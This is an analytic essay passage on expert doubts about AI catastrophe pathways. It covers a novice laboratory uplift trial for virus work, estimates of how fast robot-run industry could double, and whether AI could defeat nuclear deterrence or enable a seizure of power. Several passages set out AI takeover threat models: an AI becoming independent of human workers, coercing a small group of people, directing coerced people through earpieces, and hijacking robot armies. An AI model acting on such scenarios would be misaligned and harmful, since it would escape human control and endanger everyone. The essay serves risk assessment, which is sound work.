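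Other findings support the biologists. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to move your hands. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it grew more confident that it would have helped. Those who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least.

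The trial's conditions differed from those of a real attack. Participants were given a working laboratory and its materials, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. Real attackers would have to do more, but they could also take longer than eight weeks, study at night and work together, none of which the trial allowed. The trial also included no trained biologists, so it did not measure how much AI would help one. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

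The models were already out of date when the results appeared in February 2026. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's senior authors complains that studies this thorough often don't fit into companies' release schedules.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, published a second analysis of the trial. They read participants' conversations with the AI models and compared them with the laboratory notebooks. They focused on the DNA task because a beginner had to choose the right pieces before touching any equipment, and a good model should have been able to help with that choice.

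Rodriguez and colleagues checked what the 60 people in the AI group who asked for materials had used in their last attempt. They found that 27 had used the wrong pieces of DNA and four more had chosen a method that couldn't work, so better hands-on skill would not have helped those 31. Of the 29 who had a workable plan, 12 succeeded, or 41%. The original count implied a success rate of 21% and made it look as if most people had failed at the bench, because it treated 56 of the 60 as having asked for the correct materials. Many of them had ordered several pieces of DNA, of which only some were right.

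The 41% could be too high for everyone else, since people who planned well were probably also more careful in the hands-on work. If all 60 had used a workable plan and done as well as those 29, about 25 would have succeeded, which is 32% of the whole AI group and double the actual figure. Better advice on DNA alone would still have left the main result low. Only 18% of the group produced the virus, so no more than 18% could have finished all three core tasks unless the models had also helped more with producing the virus.

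Many of the planning errors came from the models' bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most. The newer models also handle badly worded questions much better, which matters because beginners don't know what to ask. SecureBio and RAND had both published arguments against the tacit-knowledge barrier before this, so they had some stake in the finding. But their count of who used which pieces of DNA comes from notebooks, which leaves little room for bias. Their claim about newer models rests on the models' answers to questions, and nobody has repeated the trial with those models.

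How much a reader should conclude from the trial depends on how good the models' advice was, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose she starts out 50% confident that hands-on skill would stop most beginners even if they had good advice. Had the models given good advice, so few people finishing would have been strong evidence that skill is the barrier. The chance of that result might be 90% if skill is the barrier and 30% if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 3, which would raise her confidence to 75%. But people with bad advice tend to fail whether or not skill is the barrier. With bad advice, the probabilities might be 90% and 70%, a ratio of about 1.3, and her confidence should rise only to 56%.

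Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could fairly reply that the notebooks prove her right that beginners can't recognise wrong advice, since 31 of them went into the laboratory with a plan that couldn't succeed. Her claim described 2025 well, but it matters less as the advice improves, because beginners have fewer errors to catch.

### Evidence from screens, robots and trained biologists

AI helps beginners far more when the whole task is on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of biology problems. Those with AI were about four times as accurate, with a plausible range from 2.6 to 6.9. They also beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Compared with the 1.4 from Active Site, the result suggests that lack of knowledge is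 no longer the main obstacle for most beginners, at least on questions that someone else has framed for them.

Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a laboratory pilot in 2025 in which ten novices, some with AI and some without, tried to get bacteria to make a precursor of insulin. The AI users seemed to do slightly better, but ten people are far too few to tell. The pilot is more useful for showing what went wrong. An early model kept referring to a red button on a machine that had none, which caused a good deal of confusion. A later model with better research tools made fewer such mistakes.

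AI also seems to help trained biologists with planning. Anthropic reported in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning exercise with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. Reviewers judged even the best plans not fully workable. A 2024 OpenAI study of 50 such experts and 50 students found gains too small to be statistically significant. Neither company tested whether AI improved the experts' lab work.

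Machines may also take over some of the handwork. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents in biology, researchers had a model write the instructions for a laboratory robot that joins harmless pieces of DNA. The model made errors in the robot's programming language but generally corrected them after it received the error message. The paper reports that the robot then completed the job correctly in all three attempts. Three attempts at a routine procedure are not much evidence, and people still had to set up the robot and run the trials. But the robot needed no manual practice to join DNA, a task that more than four in five of Active Site's beginners failed.

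AI agents are weaker at the judgment that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and SecureBio's scientists both consider difficult, such as adjusting a procedure to new circumstances. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) has 149 tasks drawn from changes that scientists made to published procedures. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 59%, and the other eight scored between 34% and 47%.

Choosing what to do after an experiment is harder still. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked for the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria. They were good at interpreting earlier experiments but seldom picked the right new one. The marking may be harsh, because it treats the laboratory's own decision as the correct answer when another choice could have been just as good. Given a one-sentence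 hint, agents often showed that they had the necessary knowledge, so the weakness may not last.

Even these tests begin with tidy records. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduces a test of 100 routine tasks, points out that everyday laboratory work is full of failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations. A beginner would also have to notice what was worth recording and telling the model.

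### Which doubts to keep

A biologist's claim that chatbots don't know enough to help should now carry very little weight, because Zhang and colleagues' results and the scores on the virology test directly contradict it. The claim that beginners can't learn the hands-on work has also weakened, since 55% of people with no teacher and no AI kept human cells alive for several generations. It still holds for longer and more delicate procedures.

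The doubt about judgment deserves considerable weight today. Someone has to adapt a procedure to the place where it is carried out and work out why it failed, and in 2026 the best models did this well only about half the time. But the doubt is as much about AI ability as about biology, so readers should expect to revise it with each generation of models. They could ask the biologist whether she would still object if an AI could diagnose a failed experiment as well as a senior scientist.

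Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would probably say yes, because her history is mostly about organisations. Groups have to keep a secret while sharing what they know, and carry a project through many stages that take different skills. No AI trial has tested these difficulties, and they don't depend on whether the models of 2025 gave good advice. A reader should discount this part of the biologists' case least. The difficulties aren't permanent, though. Her interviewer suggested that automation might let a group manage with fewer people, and a smaller group has fewer secrets to keep and less knowledge to share.

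All of this concerns people who lack the skill. About one in 20 of Active Site's beginners finished the core tasks with a laboratory and materials provided, so a beginner's chance of carrying out a whole project alone is probably well below that, at least with AI models like those of 2025. The argument from hand skill hardly applies to someone with a doctorate and ten years of laboratory experience. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley herself says that an assessment should depend on a person's starting point, and that a civilian biologist would have less to learn than a terrorist with no training, though it might still take years. No published laboratory trial seems to have measured how much AI would shorten that time.

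## Manufacturing and logistics: how fast could AI-run industry grow?

An AI that killed everyone today would stop working soon afterwards, because people mine the metals, make the chips and repair the power stations it depends on. RAND's team listed the ability to keep running without human maintainers as one of four things an AI would need to cause extinction. Robots might one day do the maintenance, but it would take a great many of them. How soon an AI could do without people therefore depends partly on how fast machines could build more machines.

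Ajeya Cotra of METR calls an AI self-sufficient if its robots could keep the mines, factories and power stations running, and build more of them, after a plague had killed every human. In her debate with Timothy B. Lee, she guessed that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people, and he agreed. She wants researchers to track that number as it falls. She argues that once it reaches thousands, an AI might get by with a small group of people it had coerced or won over.

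An *industrial explosion* is rapid growth in physical production once AI-run machines can build more machines like themselves without human labour. Its speed is easiest to express as a *doubling time*, the time a stock of robots or factories takes to double. The main estimates come from people outside manufacturing and are much shorter than most people in industry would expect.

### Forethought's estimate

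Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar asked how long factories would take to produce equipment worth as much as the factories themselves. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), they took the value of the physical capital in American manufacturing in 2022 and divided it by the value those factories added in a year:

$$\frac{\$5.4\text{ trillion}}{\$2.6\text{ trillion per year}} \approx 2.1\text{ years}$$

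They mistakenly gave both amounts in billions instead of trillions. US Bureau of Economic Analysis figures put manufacturing's value added at $2.6845 trillion (Economic Report of the President, *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry*, 2025) and its fixed assets at $5.464 trillion (CEIC, *United States NIPA 2023*). The mistake doesn't change the ratio between the two, so the answer is still about two years.

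This calculation could be too slow or too fast. If new machines went straight to work making others, growth would compound and the stock would double in about 1.4 years (2.1 × ln 2). But nearly half of the value added in 2022 came from non-durable goods such as food and medicines, and a cheese factory can't easily switch to making lathes. The calculation also leaves out the mines and power stations that factories depend on.

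Davidson and Hadshar adjusted for the fact that complex factories often take more than a year to build, and that human labour accounts for very roughly half the cost of making equipment. In the other direction, automated factories could run day and night, and Davidson and Hadshar thought that very capable AI managers might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They settled on a doubling time of about a year or less.

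They also tried estimating how long a robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, so a robot that worked around the clock and was twice as productive as average would do $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. They raised this estimate to between one and two years because firms would have to build new factories very quickly instead of renting space in existing ones, then lowered it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers. They trust this method less than the first, and they call the whole piece a rough research note. For comparison, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

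Forethought also expects growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it takes three doublings, and the first three last a year each, the next three would last six months each and the three after that would last three months each. There would be 512 times as many robots after just over five years. This projection extrapolates cost trends from other industries very far, so it deserves much less trust than the estimate for the first doubling.

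### Binder's estimate

Damon Binder's calculation is far more detailed. He used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection was within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

The idea is easiest to see in an economy with one industry. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and wears out 10 cents of equipment, and that producing it takes 70 cents' worth of machines and buildings. The industry has 40 cents left over to turn into new machines and buildings, so it can grow at a rate of 0.4/0.7, or 57% a year, and doubles in about 1.2 years. These numbers are invented. For many industries at once, the calculation becomes

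$$x = Ax + Dx + gKx$$

where x lists the output of every industry, A records the materials each one uses, D the equipment it wears out and K the capital it needs. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the largest growth rate g, along with the mix of industries that achieves it.

The American tables for 2017, the latest detailed set, cover 402 industries. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder could use 398 of them, and he added one industry that makes robots and another that runs data centres. He assumed that a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people because it can work around the clock. He calculated a doubling time of about a year.

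He then allowed for construction delays, which matter more when growth is fast because a half-built factory ties up machinery that could be making more machinery. With an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, the doubling time was still well under two years. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, so six months is possible, though most factories take one to two years.

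All of this describes an economy that is already mostly heavy industry. The real economy makes far more consumer goods than machine tools, and people consume about four-fifths of what it produces. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* therefore models the shift to heavy industry. In that model, machinery output could double within months because it starts so small, but energy output could not double in the first two years even if industry reinvested everything it could. Binder expects energy output to take about four years to double and another two to double again.

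The table shows how much his answer depends on the assumptions. Its last row comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, where he lets the production methods change too.

| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| American methods of 2017, with all output reinvested | About 1 year |
| The same, with construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 |
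| Robots and computing ten times as expensive, at today's factory hours | Just over 2 years |
| Starting from today's economy | About 4 years for energy output, then 2 |
| Methods redesigned for robots | 4 to 8 months |

The four-year figure is more relevant than the one-year figure for estimating when an AI could do without people, because any AI would have to start from the existing economy.

### What the estimates assume

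Both forecasts are conditional, mainly on AI already being able to do the work. Binder assumes an AI that can do any job a person could do remotely, and argues that it could also learn to operate robots. Engineers would also have to know which robots to build, and the robots would have to work reliably. Owners would have to reinvest most of what the machines made, and governments would have to let them. The tables also treat an industry's products as interchangeable, so a firm that needs more chips can get them just by spending more.

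If those conditions hold, the results are hard to dismiss. Binder writes that the usual economic forecast of slow growth is "implicitly a prediction that full automation will not happen". He is right that this is a claim about technology, but that also means his tables can't show whether full automation will happen. Someone who reposted Moorhouse (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, on an online forum made the same point, writing that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

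A production engineer could accept every number in the tables and still doubt the scenario, because Binder's arithmetic is no evidence that a robot can replace a seized bearing.

### Hands and touch

Rodney Brooks has built robots for more than thirty years. He co-founded iRobot, which made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and then Rethink Robotics, which sold thousands of robots to factories. He thinks it is "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoid robots to match people at manual work within decades.

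In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks bases his doubts mostly on the gap between robot hands and human hands. Engineers have built many robot hands with jointed fingers, but none has been strong and durable enough for real industrial use. The most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. A Fortune (2025) article on his views reports that the human hand has about 17,000 receptors that detect light touch; robots have nothing comparable.

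He also criticises how companies train their robots. Tesla and Figure, another maker of humanoids, collect videos of people doing chores and hope that a learning system will work out the movements, but a video doesn't record how hard someone grips a cup. Brooks argues that AI learned speech, images and language from large datasets only after engineers had worked out how to prepare the data. For speech, they could draw on decades of telephone research into which parts of a sound listeners need.

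Brooks has a commercial interest in this argument. His company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he complains that investors ask why they should fund it when two-legged robots will soon take most jobs. The commercial interests on the other side are much larger. Elon Musk has said that Tesla's humanoid robot could bring in $30 trillion in revenue.

Binder replies that most work doesn't need a human-like hand. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch. A machine doesn't need to grip a welding torch if an engineer can bolt it to the machine's arm. Binder also sorts the work that a self-copying economy would need by type of task. More than half of it is either unnecessary without human workers or could be done from a desk, 6% is operating vehicles and similar machines, and 8% is inspecting and measuring. The remaining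 third takes movement and manual skill. About half of that third is in factories, where engineers can rearrange the work to suit robots, and most of the rest is outdoors or in repair.

Amputees who work with a hook are good evidence against the claim that work requires touch, but they control the hook with a human brain. Binder assumes that an AI could control a simple gripper equally well, while Brooks doubts that today's methods will produce such control. That part of the dispute is about AI ability, where Brooks has less of an advantage than he has on the design of fingers.

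A recent test went against the sceptics. In 2025 Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, published a list of fifteen household tasks that an eight-year-old could do but that he thought were beyond the robots of the time. They included hanging up a dress shirt with a sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. Within months, the company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them, using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Holson has since published a harder list, which no robot had completed when Binder wrote about it.

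The demonstrations are fairly strong evidence that robots can manage without a sense of touch more often than Brooks suggested. They are much weaker evidence about factories, because a company can film a task until it succeeds, while an assembly line worker has to succeed thousands of times in a row. None of the tasks required much force, either. Binder himself guesses that robots couldn't do a few per cent of the necessary work if people tried to automate everything today. He is least sure about work done by feel in places the worker can't see, and about handling floppy things such as bundles of wire.

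### Breakdowns and scattered jobs

Lee thinks the hands are only part of the problem. He points out that a human body works for decades in all sorts of conditions, and that a cut finger heals. Nobody will buy a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out.

At Binder's prices, a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock does about $5,000 of work a week, so it earns back its cost in six weeks. A robot that was beyond repair after one week would lose most of the $30,000. But robots that lasted one year instead of ten would probably not slow growth much, because robots make up a small part of the capital in Binder's model. Even when he made both robots and computing ten times as expensive, the economy doubled in just over two years. Lee's objection is therefore very strong if robots break down every week, but fairly weak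 if they merely wear out sooner than a car.

Repairs are also among the hardest jobs to automate. Every breakdown is different, and the broken part is often in a cramped space designed for human arms. By Binder's count, installation, maintenance and repair make up only about 6% of the labour, but a factory that can't fix its machines soon stops running.

Lee's other objection is that the work is too spread out for a small group of people to do. Somebody has to climb telephone poles, crawl under floors to connect cables and deal with whatever goes wrong at a particular mine in Chile. A robot might do 99% of such a job, he says, but a person still has to be there for the rest. He thinks the work would take tens of millions of people.

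Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these jobs, much as language models learned to write essays and answer history questions at about the same time. She thinks poor control holds robots back more than poor bodies do. An AI's economy could also drop much of what people do now, since it would have no use for restaurants or schools. But it would still need copper, and people or machines at the mine to extract it.

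Lee writes about robotics but doesn't build robots, so his expertise is interactional at most. He does have some relevant experience, having been wrong about delivery robots. He suspects that repair costs, human labour and thin profits have together kept them from spreading faster, but he says he couldn't tell exactly.

### Know-how and single suppliers

The bioweapon factory at Stepnogorsk had full written protocols and still needed years to make its product. Lee thinks that, similarly, if everyone in the chip industry vanished, leaving the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings a machine needs to avoid a particular fault. He adds that he doesn't know the semiconductor industry well enough to have a strong view.

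Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because chip production is so profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could do an unfamiliar job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee accepts that companies will try to train AI this way. His thought experiment works well against an AI that kills everyone suddenly, before it has learned to run the plants. It works less well against an AI that has worked beside the technicians for ten years, which would already have much of their knowledge and could pass it to every copy of itself. But some of the knowledge is about one machine in one building, as the staff at Stepnogorsk found, and Tesla ran into trouble by automating a process before the process ran steadily.

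Supply-chain specialists have a further reason for doubt, because a shortage of a part that only one firm makes can stop a whole factory, however little the part costs. Makers of the most advanced chips, for example, need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. A table that combines thousands of products into one industry can't show this kind of dependence.

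A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* thought that doubling the output of leading chips every year might well be the main obstacle. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the capital that the economy he describes needs, and that industry could make up for long waiting times by building more capacity. But he said he hadn't investigated in detail and might have missed a bottleneck hidden inside a larger sector. The commenter doubted that money could speed up such a complicated industry so much. An engineer who has built a chip plant would know far more about that than either of them.

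The answer matters more if AI needs a lot of computing. Binder assumes that a $425,000 share of a data centre can replace about 130 workers. He bases this on an estimate of the human brain's computing power that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. If the actual requirement were a thousand times higher, replacing each worker would take more than $3 million of equipment. Binder agrees that this would slow growth considerably, but he expects better software to reduce the requirement quickly.

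### Willow Run

People who expect rapid industrial growth often point to the Second World War, when American car companies switched to making weapons. In 1940 Henry Ford said his company could build 1,000 aeroplanes a day. Aircraft makers were scornful. The armed forces constantly changed their aircraft designs, whereas a car stayed much the same for a year, and airframes needed more precise work than car bodies. James Kindelberger, the head of North American Aviation, compared the idea to expecting blacksmiths to learn watchmaking overnight.

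Charles Sorensen, who ran production at Ford, visited the Consolidated Aircraft plant in San Diego in January 1941. Consolidated hoped to build one B-24 bomber a day. By his own later account, Sorensen spent that night sketching a plant that would build one an hour. Construction of the plant began that spring at Willow Run, near Detroit.

Much then went wrong for the reasons the aircraft makers had given. Consolidated's drawings left out things its own workers knew, so Ford's staff had to redraw them. Ford made expensive steel dies for stamping parts, and the army's design changes made some of them useless. Many workers left, partly because there was little housing nearby. Willow Run finished only a few dozen bombers in 1942.

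By the spring of 1944 the plant was producing more than 400 bombers a month, or about one every working hour. Sorensen was right about what it could do, but reaching that rate took more than three years. The aircraft makers were right about the difficulties, though if they thought car makers could never overcome them, they were mistaken. Ford's 1,000 a day was unrealistic, since the whole country made about 96,000 military aircraft in 1944, or roughly 260 a day.

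American output still grew extraordinarily fast from about 19,000 military aircraft in 1941, doubling every 1.3 years, which is close to the rate Binder calculates for a whole automated economy. But the aircraft industry could take workers, metal and machine tools from other industries. Total American industrial production took about four years to double, from 1939 to 1943, and it started with idle factories and millions of unemployed people. Binder's figure for the first doubling of energy output is similar, at four years. His economy might start with less idle capacity, but robots could work longer hours than people, and industry could keep making more of them.

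The precedent is much less useful for judging whether robots could do the work. Willow Run employed about 40,000 people at its peak, and those workers found out why the parts didn't fit. Its history shows how fast industry can grow when it has capable workers, and Brooks and Lee doubt that AI will meet that condition soon.

### Which doubts change the date and which change the outcome

Most of these objections describe obstacles that would delay an industrial explosion. Only the objection that people may always have to do some of the work could change the outcome.

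Binder is not very worried about this possibility. If people still had to do one task in 20, he says, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That would take a little over four doublings, or roughly eight years on his schedule, and he expects AI to have automated the last tasks by then. Jones and Tonetti, two economists who study automation, are more worried about such "weak links". In their model, the tasks that improve slowly limit total output, however fast the automated ones improve.

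Binder's answer is a good one to the question of how rich or powerful an AI-run economy could become, but it doesn't help an AI that wants to do without people. If people still had to do one task in 20, an economy 20 times the size of today's would need as many workers as today's does, and the AI would depend on them throughout. Lee's last 1% of each job therefore matters much more to an extinction scenario than to one of rapid growth.

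It matters less to a scenario in which an AI takes control and keeps people alive to work for it. Lee thinks an AI could in principle run a society of people who wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Whether they would is a question for people who study coercion, since a roboticist has no special knowledge of it.

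The table lists what each objection would change and what evidence should make a reader give it less weight.

| Objection | What it changes if it is right | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hands lack touch | The date, and also the outcome if some necessary jobs always need touch | Robots that do unfamiliar manual jobs in a working factory for months |
| Robots break down too often | The date | Cheap robots that run for years between major repairs |
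| Jobs are varied and scattered | The date, and also the outcome if people always have to do the last part | Mines and power lines that need no local crews |
| Know-how isn't written down | The date | An AI that starts up a new chip plant without experienced staff |
| Some parts have only one supplier | The date | A new supplier that catches up within a year or two |
| Governments forbid it or owners don't reinvest | The outcome, if all the major countries hold back | A large country that lets automated industry expand freely |

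Binder doubts that every government would restrict the robots, because any country that allowed them would soon be far richer than its neighbours. This is a political forecast, and his tables provide no support for it.

Even Lee puts only a 10–20% chance on AI never becoming self-sufficient. His median forecast is 50 years, and he gives less than a 10% chance that it happens within 20. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten. Their disagreement therefore matters a great deal when estimating the risk of extinction over the next decade, but much less over the next century, because Lee also expects self-sufficient AI by then.

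## War: can AI overturn deterrence or win by force?

An AI that still depended on human miners and electricians would have a strong reason not to kill everyone, but it could help someone conquer them. Military specialists doubt two pathways to conquest. In one, a state uses AI to find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, then forces the rival to give in to its demands. In the other, an AI, or a small group commanding one, seizes power with weapons that need no soldiers.

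Nuclear states deter attack by keeping a *second-strike capability*, meaning that enough of their weapons would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker in return. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in Foreign Affairs in 2025 that AI probably won't remove this capability. They explained their reasons at length on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

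### What a disarming strike requires

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, takes the opposite view. He used to evaluate AI models and now works on AI policy, so he is an insider on AI and an outsider on nuclear forces. By his account, an attacker would have to do all of the following at about the same time:

- prevent or outrun *launch on warning*, the practice of firing back as soon as sensors detect an attack
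- find and sink the submarines at sea
- find and hit the mobile launchers, which are large trucks carrying missiles
- destroy the missiles in hardened silos
- shoot down whatever survives
- overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons

Pimpale thinks this is physically possible but has so far cost too much. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s.

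A strike to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces is easiest in peacetime, Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* Russia and China then keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, where they are easy to find, and most of their submarines in port, with only a handful hidden at sea. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, while he thinks leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a reply. This is a good answer to specialists who doubt such a strike could work because mobile launchers are hard to find. A government could keep more launchers on the road, but only if it recognized the danger.

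Sinking every submarine and intercepting the surviving warheads are still very large problems for an attacker. If four submarines are at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of sinking each one, the chance of sinking all four is only 81%. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55% chance of hitting its target. If the shots are independent, firing six at a warhead would stop it more than 99% of the time. Doing this against 100 warheads would take 600 interceptors, and the chance of stopping all 100 would still be only 43%.

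Pimpale proposes putting about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, a plan that depends on the tenfold saving. He supports that figure with the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 31–51% of their money on production and launches and the rest on research and administration. If AI did all the research and administration for free, costs would fall two- or threefold. A tenfold cut would also require production to become three to five times cheaper. This isn't absurd, since he points out that some parts cost far more than their materials, but two companies' accounts can't establish such a forecast about manufacturing.

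### Why submarines are hard to find

The strongest objection to a disarming strike is that ocean physics makes submarines hard to find. Sea water blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly hunt submarines by sound, and nuclear submarines are already so hard to hear that they occasionally collide. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains why better software can't fully make up for quieter submarines and noisier seas. A program that responds to fainter sounds also produces more false alarms, and sound fluctuates unpredictably as it travels through water.

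The size of the ocean makes this much worse. If a sensor can detect a submarine within a distance r, the number of sensors needed to watch an area A continuously is at least

$$N = \frac{A}{\pi r^2}$$

American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. If each sensor could detect a submarine up to 5 kilometres away, a figure invented for illustration, watching 30 million square kilometres would take about 380,000 sensors. With half that range, it would take 1.5 million. Detection ranges seem to be shrinking, since *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming is shortening the distance at which sound reveals a submarine in most of the areas it studied.

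Pimpale hopes to avoid the problem by detecting submarines from space. Radar satellites can pick out the wake of a moving submarine in some conditions, and he writes that laser satellites could see down to 200 metres in clear weather. He accepts that both would give only glimpses, and that underwater drones would have to track the submarines. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, found that of the technologies in this debate, only AI processing of passive sonar data would improve detection. He expects the improvement to be gradual and thinks a threat to missile submarines in the coming decades is highly unlikely.

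Some scientists disagree. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues at the Australian National University warned in *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) that the task of hiding submarines from future sensors might prove "insuperable". The engineer David Stupples expects the oceans to become transparent in the mid-2030s, according to Asia Times. Stefanick and Sanchez wrote several years after the Australian report and had more recent AI to consider, which is some reason to prefer their view.

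The size of the ocean also protects some countries' submarines more than others'. Russia and China have noisier submarines, so they keep them in *bastions*, defended waters near home. Stefanick thinks new sensors will help the defender there too, because a navy can install and maintain them more easily off its own coast than off an enemy's. But Winter-Levy says the American navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, partly because they had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. He doesn't think it ever came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal.

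### Decoys, spare systems and an attack nobody can rehearse

AI has a better chance of finding mobile missiles on land. Satellites already collect more pictures than analysts can look at, and AI sorts pictures well. But the defender can respond cheaply by covering roads with netting, driving at night or under cloud, and building dummy trucks. MacDonald concludes in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that simple measures like these can keep mobile missiles safe today, and that technical measures could keep them safe for the near future.

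Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, makes a more general argument in a book that Lin (2025) reviews in *More Data Is Not the Answer*. Extra sensors don't help much if the enemy is feeding them false information, because an analyst still needs to know which data to ignore. The work of combining the data can also grow faster than computers improve. As a simplified example, suppose satellites see 50 vehicles, each of which could be a launcher or a decoy, and the clues about one vehicle depend on what the others are. There are about 10¹⁵ ways to sort them. If a computer could check all of these in a day, one a thousand times as fast could check every possibility for only about 60 vehicles in the same time.

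Lin adds that this difficulty applies to the worst cases, and that approximate answers often take far less computing. That is encouraging for a general on an ordinary battlefield, but should be much less so for someone planning a disarming strike, because the enemy is trying to create the worst case and an approximate list of launchers may omit one that then fires. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Geist expects AI to be at least as useful for deception, and calls the result a "fog of war machine".

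An attacker might instead try to stop the order to retaliate. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, where they would probably survive a direct hit. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on the order to launch if its leaders were dead. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to interfere and the hardest to assess, but he still thinks it is more likely to give an attacker more time than to prevent retaliation altogether.

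The attacker could never rehearse any of this against the real target. A test on a rival's command network might look like the start of a war, and a simulation would leave out whatever the rival had kept secret. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a report that an AI had found every Chinese nuclear weapon. A president who acted on it would be risking the country's cities on software that had never done the job before.

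The table shows which of these objections come from physics and how far they would survive much faster research.

| Objection | Kind of objection | Could much faster research remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Water blocks radar, and noise hides quiet submarines | Physical limit | No, though sensors that pick up other traces might get round part of it |
| Watching the oceans takes too many sensors | Too expensive | Perhaps, but rivals would see the sensors arriving |
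| Interceptors cost more than the missiles they stop | Too expensive | Yes, if costs fall for the attacker and not for the defender |
| Launchers hide among decoys | The enemy would respond | For a time, until the enemy responds again |
| Deep bunkers survive a direct hit | Physical limit | No, but an attacker might cut their communications |
| Nobody can rehearse the attack | No known method | Only partly, since simulations lack the enemy's secrets |

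Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast AI progress could change their conclusion if it gave a state new abilities faster than its rivals could adapt. Rivals would notice a hundred thousand new satellites but might not notice that an enemy had suddenly become much better at analysing the data it already had. Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough lead would need two to five years to prepare a strike, which would give defenders some time. Winter-Levy also expects armies and governments to change much more slowly than laboratories.

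None of this makes nuclear war unlikely. A government that fears losing its missiles may drive its launchers faster, let junior officers fire the missiles, or launch on a warning it hasn't checked, whether or not its rival could disarm it. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that states with less confidence in their second strike are more likely to use AI in dangerous ways. The specialists' doubts should therefore lower the probability that one state disarms another by much more than they lower the probability of a nuclear war. RAND expects some people to survive such a war, but it could kill many millions.

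### Seizing power with autonomous weapons

*Automating the Kill Chain* quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who worries that democratic governments could turn autonomous weapons on their own people to seize power. A military logistician would ask how those weapons would be kept supplied and repaired. Robots need charged batteries, ammunition, spare parts and someone to fit them, even though they don't eat or sleep. A drone that explodes on its target also has to be replaced.

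The machines also need orders, which an enemy can interfere with. Responsible Statecraft's *What happens if the robot army is defeated?* argues that connecting a weapon to a network gives opponents a way to defeat it remotely, and cites more than 12,000 cyberattacks on the US Defense Department between 2015 and 2021. According to Palladium's *War by Other Means*, both sides in Ukraine now steer some drones through fibre-optic cables, which can't be jammed but limit the drones' range. A fully autonomous weapon needs no link while it fights, but without one its owner can't easily call it back.

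The risk of hacking also makes the takeover scenario more plausible, because an AI that could break into a robot army wouldn't need to build one.

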